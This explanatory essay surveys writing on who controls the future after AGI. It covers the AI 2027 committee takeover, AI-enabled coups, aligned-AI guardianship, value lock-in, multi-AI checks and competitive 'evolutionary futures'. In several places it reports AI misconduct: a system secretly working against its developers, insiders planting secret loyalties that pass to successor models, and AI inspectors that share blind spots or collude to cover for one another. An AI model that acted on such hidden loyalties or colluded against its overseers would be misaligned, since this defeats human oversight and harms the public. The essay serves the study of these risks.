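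*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, shows how that contest might begin. In one of its two endings, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI race, find evidence that the company's best system is working against them. A joint committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. The president then effectively shuts down the AGI projects of five competitors and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, which ends up with half the world's supply.

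The committee grows to include five to ten executives and five to ten officials, one of whom is the president. The whole committee must approve any change to the "Spec", the document that sets out the AI systems' goals and whom they obey. Members can also read one another's conversations with the systems, which makes it harder to ask a superintelligence for help with a plot. A few people still fantasise about taking over the world, but those willing to try hold back because their allies might lose their nerve or the AI might betray them.

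A summary on the AI 2027 website calls this ending a "committee takeover". It turns out well because the committee's members use their power in a way that is "largely good for the world", but the arrangement doesn't force them to. Members can restrain one another, but people outside the committee have no such check on them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they do not recommend this ending as a plan.

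Fear of betrayal can hold a small group together, depending on its size. Suppose the members decide everything by majority vote and each wants as much power as possible. In a group of three, two can expel the third and then share power safely, because neither can outvote the other. In a group of four, three could expel the fourth, but two of them could then expel the third. Any of the three might be expelled next, so they have reason to leave the group as it is. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled purges of this kind in 2008.

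The committee in *AI 2027* can change the Spec only if every member approves, so a majority can't rewrite it to exclude the rest. But this rule also keeps the existing version in force until everyone agrees to change it, which gives whoever drafted it a lasting advantage.

A group could also bypass the committee. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes several ways to do this. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey them personally. A company insider could give a system a secret loyalty, which the system might then build into its successors. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup. The report recommends training AI systems to follow the law, checking them for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Nobody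 has carried out such a coup, so nobody knows how well these defences would work.

Amodei shares this fear in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he worries that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. His list of those who might misuse AI to seize power starts with China's Communist Party, followed by democratic governments, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, and he acknowledges that he runs an AI company himself.

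In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball (2026) also names concentrated power as his main long-run concern. He leads an OpenAI team that studies it, but writes in a personal capacity. The title comes from James Madison, who doubted that written limits alone could restrain people in power. Rulers' dependence on people has helped to keep those limits in force, and Ball, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that automation will end that dependence.

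### Giving the power to the machine

If no group of people can be trusted with a superintelligence, one answer is to let an aligned AI hold some of the power. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, finds this plausible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* (2026), he argues that attempts to divide control among officials would probably fail, because somebody still has to command the military. He adds that the defenders of freedom would have to defeat every would-be dictator, since a single success would be enough.

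Alexander compares government to a service, and asks why people should not automate it if machines do it better. He rejects the idea that AI should rule at people's expense, and discusses five ways it might hold power for their benefit. He calls the most modest "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. Such a guardian can be dangerous. The army overthrew an elected government in 1960, and the new regime hanged the prime minister the following year. An aligned AI would have no career or rivals of its own, but it would still have to decide when a government had broken the rules, and somebody would have to write the rules it followed.

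In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes this plan but thinks the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence at all. That would also need enforcement, so the question of who would enforce it remains.

### Values that never change

A bad government today eventually faces new leaders and new ideas. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to stop either from changing an institution's goals. They call it "value lock-in" when one set of values, or one group of rulers, is fixed in place for a very long time.

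An institution could store a detailed description of its values, along with AI systems able to interpret them in new situations. It would keep many copies in different places and correct errors by comparing them. AGI systems would enforce the values, and the institution could check each system against a stored original and replace any that had drifted from it. Such an institution might last for millions or even trillions of years if no outsider was strong enough to overthrow it.

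Protecting the text from accidental corruption would be relatively easy. The institution could keep nine copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and restore them all annually to match the majority. An error would then survive only if at least five copies failed in the same year, which would happen about once in eight trillion years if failures were independent. But someone with permission to edit all nine copies could change them in an afternoon, so a lasting lock-in would also require that nobody kept that permission.

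Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman show that lock-in could be feasible, but not that anyone will choose it. Their argument also depends on people solving alignment well enough for the enforcers to keep their original goals. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds other routes to lasting control, including rulers who never die. It says these routes are likely enough to prepare for, though without much confidence that any of them will happen.

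Some people would welcome a permanent ban on torture or a permanent right to vote, but they would have to choose before learning what later generations might teach them. The United States Constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and another clause barred any amendment to this protection until then. The protection expired on that date, but an AI might permanently enforce a similar rule that had no end date.

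### Keeping power divided

David Brin, a science-fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, argues that rivalry works when rules prevent cheating. On his blog in 2016, he gave the examples of markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, where people try to beat one another and gain by exposing an opponent's mistakes. In a 2023 essay for Wired, he proposed similar competition among AI systems. They would have separate, lasting identities, and some would be rewarded for catching others that misbehaved. People might use one superintelligence against another, just as a client who can't judge a clever lawyer's argument can hire another clever lawyer to attack it.

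In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) also wants many AI systems to check one another. He thinks several competing companies are much safer than one. He also thinks that models anyone can download reduce the danger of monopoly further, and would give people who defend computer systems the same tools as attackers.

Checks by multiple AI systems fail if the systems share the same blind spots. Suppose four AI inspectors each miss 20% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss only 0.16%. But if half of each inspector's misses come from a weakness they all share, all four will miss about 10%. Adding more inspectors with the same weakness would hardly help. The systems might also agree to cover for one another, especially if they had more in common with each other than with the people they worked for.

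Rivalry also needs competitors of similar strength. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) changes *AI 2027* so that two other companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. But the original scenario includes an AI that makes research 70 times faster, and at that speed one month of work equals almost six years of progress at the old pace. The followers could check the leader only if they were also accelerating, or if the leader had to stop and wait for an inspection.

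Brin adds that without regulation, cheaters always ruin competition. So somebody has to be strong enough to enforce the rules on every AI company and AI system. An enforcer stronger than all of them together would be close to a singleton, but the strongest competitors might ignore a weaker one.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, hopes to reduce the need for such an enforcer. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Good defences would let small groups stay independent without a world government to protect them, as mountains helped Switzerland do. People could then tolerate some bad actors, because no single one could ruin everyone else.

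The plan fails wherever attack stays much easier than defence. Amodei thinks defenders may be able to keep up in computer security, but he is less hopeful about biology, where a germ can spread quickly while doctors have to detect the germ, develop a treatment and get it to huge numbers of people. Naam says he would reconsider his support for widespread AI if a model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction.

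Dividing power between countries would also do little to protect people from their own governments. Amodei warns that the world could split into blocs like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each able to resist the others and to crush its own citizens. His policy essay for Anthropic therefore calls for limits inside democracies too. Courts or a legal panel might have an off-switch for autonomous weapons, and police would not use them at all. A citizen facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's. These limits would work only if the people in power could not disable the off-switch first. Between countries, Amodei prefers a coalition of sovereign states to a world government.

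In a January 2025 essay, Buterin also suggested a fallback in case defence falls behind. The most powerful AI chips would have a lock, and would keep running only if three international bodies approved every week. The bodies would have a singleton's power to pause AI development everywhere, but not its other powers. They could not use the lock to favour one country, because they would have to approve all the chips or none of them. The lock would fail if a country secretly made chips without it, or if one government gained control of enough of the bodies to decide when the world's AI could run.

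## Would unrestrained competition lead to a future nobody chose?

Rivals who keep one another in check still compete, and competition can change how everyone lives without anyone deciding that it should. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

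A future is evolutionary if it differs greatly and lastingly from what the most powerful actors would have picked if they could have agreed beforehand. It need not be bad. A compromise that leaves every party a little disappointed does not count, because the parties agreed to it. A society where businesses compete for customers under deliberately adopted rules does not count either.

### How farming spread

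Assadi's main example is the rise of agriculture. An acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of wild plants and game. Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers. When the farmers run short of land and move into the next valley, they outnumber the foragers there by ten to one. The foragers can leave, fight and probably lose, or start farming. Over thousands of years, contests like this turned nearly everyone into a farmer.

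Early farmers ate worse and fell ill more often than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A band of foragers who foresaw the whole process and hated it could decide only for themselves, and if they kept foraging, their farming neighbours' grandchildren would take the land.

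Rich countries today seem to have escaped this kind of pressure. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions make their economies less competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why the escape may be temporary. Once growth reaches its physical limits, a rising population could push income per person back to subsistence. Technology also changes so fast now that no set of institutions has time to displace the others before conditions change again. If progress slowed, the most competitive institutions would have thousands of years to spread.

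### What could prevent it

A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Creating one would risk a worldwide tyranny, and the government would also have to last. One that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

Independent powers might instead coordinate among themselves. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one place a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves fairly easily because a boat in the wrong place is hard to hide, but it is harder for governments to monitor each other's computers.

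Jon Hovi and colleagues have suggested that countries joining a climate treaty should deposit a large sum that they would lose by cheating. This could work for other treaties, as long as the deposit was larger than the gain from cheating. But if a country could dominate the world by cheating, hardly any deposit would be large enough.

Rivals could also build a machine together to enforce their agreement, if each could be sure that the other had not tampered with it. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard tampering can be to detect. Contestants had to write software that would give false results when checking nuclear warheads, but whose code would look sound to expert readers. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

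Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this by showing one another their code. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that this will work, because if those systems resemble today's, their code may be about as hard to read as a brain.

A group with strong enough defences could ignore its competitors without needing anyone's agreement. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean went on foraging long after farmers had taken most of the good land on the continents, because farmers could not reach them. Ships ended that protection, and the Sentinelese, an Andaman people who still live by foraging, now depend partly on the Indian government, which forbids outsiders to approach their island. In space, the protection might be permanent, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put separate groups of galaxies out of one another's reach.

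### Putting a number on it

Assadi turns these three safeguards into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If someone puts these chances at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. The second and third chances must assume that the earlier failures have already happened. A world that failed to form a government might also be bad at treaties, so the chance of failing to coordinate could be higher than it would otherwise seem.

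The true probability could be above 0.15, because a world government might not restrain competition. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance were 20%, the figure would fall to 0.12.

These numbers are illustrations, and Assadi endorses none of them. The formula shows how confident a person must be to dismiss the possibility. If the three chances are equal, each must be less than about 0.215 for the bound to fall below 1%. A person would therefore need to be almost 80% sure that each safeguard would work, even assuming the earlier ones had failed.

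The bound also assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. For example, the way of life that won the competition might happen to be one that most people wanted. If there were a 30% chance that something else would prevent one when all three safeguards were missing, 0.15 would fall to 0.105.

### Workers that anyone can copy

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes one possible evolutionary future in unusual detail. Engineers make an "em", or brain emulation, by scanning a particular person's brain and running a model of it on a computer. The em thinks and behaves as that person would. Once it has learned a job, its owner can make a million copies that already know how to do it.

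Copying drives down wages. Suppose the hardware and power for an em accountant cost $2 an hour, and accountants earn $50. Anyone with the right to run another copy can make $48 an hour from it, but each extra accountant pushes the wage down. Copying stays profitable until the wage falls close to $2. If an em demands more, the job will go to another em who accepts the lower wage.

Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of the hardware once ems of 1,000 different people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. In this example, that means $8 an hour or less. A worldwide limit on copying could keep wages up, but governments would need intrusive surveillance to enforce it.

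A typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain and might work 12 hours of each day it experienced. Most would be temporary copies that ended after a short task. Even so, ems need not go hungry or fall ill, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. Most wages would go to copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people.

Ordinary humans could not live on an em's wage. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that all humans would quickly have to retire, but that as a group they would be rich and get richer fast, because they would own land and shares in an economy he expects to double every month or so. If $1,000 of savings grew with that economy, it would become about $4 million in a year. Someone without savings would have nothing, so Hanson advises people to own assets instead of relying on wages.

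On Econlib, Bryan Caplan calls this a comforting vision, because humans would be fabulously wealthy owners and ems their workers. But he doubts that such growth is possible, since even planning rules could slow it. He would be amazed if ems so much as doubled today's growth rate.

Caplan also doubts that the humans in Hanson's scenario would keep their property, which Hanson again relies on a shared legal system to protect. Caplan replies that ems live through their history very quickly. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in one human year, the chance of a seizure would be about 40% within one year and 63% within two. The 0.5% is a supposition, and a legal system that had survived many generations might become more secure. But the calculation shows how a danger that ems would consider remote could reach humans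 within months. Caplan does not expect ems to seize human property, because he thinks owners would copy the most docile workers.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, and the progress of AI since 2016 makes that order look unlikely. But the argument about wages requires only that workers be cheap to copy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies it to AGI. New technology might keep human wages up for a while by making labour more productive. In the long run, land and energy would limit production, because investment cannot create more of them, and wages could then fall too low for a person to live on.

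### A rich society with nobody in it

Hanson's ems still have friends, jokes and love affairs. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom described how competition might eliminate even these.

In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds improve themselves by buying standard parts. A mind might first replace its ability to do arithmetic with a faster module, much as a company hires an outside firm to run its payroll. It might then replace its ability to plan, and later its ability to hold a conversation. Each replacement makes it more productive, and minds that refuse fall behind. In the end there might be no conscious beings left, although the economy would go on inventing and building. This could happen only if intelligent work doesn't require consciousness, and nobody knows whether it does.

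In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but give up everything except work. Humour, art, sport and parenting take time that a rival can spend earning more. People may enjoy some of these activities because they helped our ancestors show off their abilities to mates and allies. Minds that could prove their abilities by letting an auditor test them would have less reason to pursue such activities.

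Even a small difference in how much minds reinvest could eventually shift most wealth to those that reinvest more. Suppose some minds reinvest everything they earn and double their wealth every month, while the rest spend a tenth of their earnings on enjoying themselves and grow by 90% a month. If the first group starts with a millionth of the wealth, it will own half after about 22 years. At growth rates of 10% and 9% a year, the same change would take about 1,500 years, so a faster economy would leave much less time to notice the problem and agree on a response.

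Bostrom concluded that under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy that changed what competition rewards could prevent a future nobody chose. For example, a wealth tax could support people's leisure, but any country that refused to collect it could grow faster than the others.

The best-known popular statement of the problem is Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Alexander imagines rats that arrive on an empty island and at first have plenty of time to make art. Their numbers grow until food is scarce. Some then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and the others have to do the same or starve, so the island ends up without art even though no rat wanted that. Alexander hopes people will build a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end such competition.

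### Copying the winning strategy

The artistic rats lose because they insist on making art during the famine. If they could wait, they might spend every hour looking for food until they were safe, and make art afterwards.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalised this reply as the "strategy-stealing assumption". The name comes from game theory, where it describes a proof that one player can do at least as well as another by using the other's strategy. Suppose people who want parks control 60% of the world's machines, and someone who wants only paperclips controls the rest. Both need factories, energy and security first. If the people do whatever the paperclip-maker would do in their place, they should still control about 60% later, and can then build parks.

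The earliest version of this argument that Assadi knows of is Carl Shulman's, from 2012. Shulman compared two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to create happy lives and one that wants only to keep expanding. Their probes would carry nearly the same equipment, because any probe needs engines, tools and an enormous store of technical knowledge. An instruction to create happy lives on arrival would take up very little extra memory. If it slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would arrive less than four days late after travelling ten billion light years at close to the speed of light.

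The expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can travel, so the tiny handicap from the delay wouldn't add up enough to matter, the way it would if space were endless. The error correction that could make value lock-in possible would also keep the probes' values from drifting.

This helps only people whose values allow them to wait. Parents who want their children to be happy now cannot postpone that happiness for a billion years. Others may have values that rule out the winning strategy. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, lists several cases. Some people refuse to lie or steal, and some could win only by causing suffering they consider worse than losing. People with human bodies have to protect them, while a program can move to another computer. Reckless competitors may also win because they don't take time to consider whether their plan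 is wise.

Caring about what happens after a defeat can also be a disadvantage. Suppose a careful faction values its own victory at 3, a rival's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0, while the rival values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The careful faction goes first, and each in turn may attack, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning. Attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the careful faction. If it waits, the rival will attack, because attacking is worth 1.8 to the rival and peace is worth only 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the careful faction. Surrendering is worth 2, because the rival then wins with no risk of ruin, so the careful faction surrenders even though it had the same weapons and the first move.

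Carlsmith thinks "Meditations on Moloch" does not adequately separate two problems. The first arises in an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an enforceable agreement would help both. The second is a rival that likes the race itself, which Carlsmith calls a "locust" because all it wants is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Unlike somebody who wants paperclips, a locust has no reason not to burn a galaxy for a slightly faster start towards the next one, so its rivals have no deal to offer it.

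How much locusts could take depends on whether they can overrun those who stop to build something. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated a chance of perhaps 80% that defence has the advantage in space, and concluded that ignoring locusts might reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The estimate is a guess about weapons that nobody has built. If defence turns out to be weak, the remaining option is to prevent locusts from arising or to restrain them, which requires a powerful coalition or a world authority.

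### When competition rewards cooperation

Competition produced human beings and their kindness, so it does not always destroy what people value. Beren (2026) argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that it could produce similar values among AI systems. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone. Affection holds such a group together, and anger makes its members willing to punish cheats. Beren thinks competition created the values we recognise, while easy conditions, such as the plentiful food that lets Alexander's rats make art, mostly let behaviour drift at random.

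Competition also doesn't have to make everyone alike. Plankton compete for the same sunlight, yet the sea contains a huge variety of species. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success.

Cooperation depends on the chance that the parties will meet again. Suppose two traders each earn 3 a day if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5 that day. If the victim never trusts the cheat again, cheating gains 2 today but loses 2 each later day they trade. Honesty therefore earns at least as much on average if the chance of trading again after each day is at least one half.

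Beren gives other conditions for cooperation, including good communication, gains from trade and roughly equal power. The strongest AI system could still have to cooperate if the others could defeat it together. Limits on thinking also matter, since people follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out when stealing would be safe. An AI system that could work this out every time might cooperate for centuries without having any principles.

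Even under good conditions, cooperation mainly protects those who can help or hurt the other parties, so AI systems might treat one another honourably and still neglect people.

Competition between states sometimes disciplined rulers in Europe, but it would put generous rulers at a disadvantage if machines did all the work and fighting. A state that spent a tenth of its output on its citizens would have less to invest than a rival that spent nothing. However, at a 2025 workshop described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, for instance when there are only two states.

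### Would different descendants be a loss?

Hanson questions whether people should mind being replaced by creatures with other values. He thinks habits and attitudes have changed through history mainly because people adapted to new circumstances, rather than because of moral progress. Foragers would have found farmers as strange as farmers would find us. Ems (emulations of human brains) would be poorer than people in rich countries today, so he expects them to return to some of the values of farmers, such as honour, religion and hard work. He asks readers to see the ems' world as its inhabitants would before disowning them, as parents should with children whose values they dislike. He also thinks that world does well by utilitarian standards, since an enormous number of ems would find their lives worth living.

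Caplan replies on Econlib that his descendants are the biological humans, whom Hanson's book barely discusses. He accuses Hanson of assuming that ems are as human as anyone else while claiming to avoid the philosophy of mind. If ems had no experiences, their world would be as empty as the one Bostrom feared, even if they seemed cheerful.

Caplan also doubts that the lives of ems (emulated human minds) would be good. Hanson argues that modern employers hardly ever use pain to motivate skilled workers, which suggests it works poorly. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if treated this way, but that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard because they feared execution. An em might be unable to quit if its owner controlled the computer it ran on. Whether owners could use pain would therefore depend on the law, which competition could weaken if cruelty were profitable.

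If owners copied people who loved their work, most ems might be sincerely happy. Selection would not make their happiness less real, since evolution also shaped what humans enjoy. But other valuable things could still have disappeared. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, but points out that the best possible future could be many times better than one that is merely good. A world of happy ems could therefore still be far worse than the future people might have chosen together.
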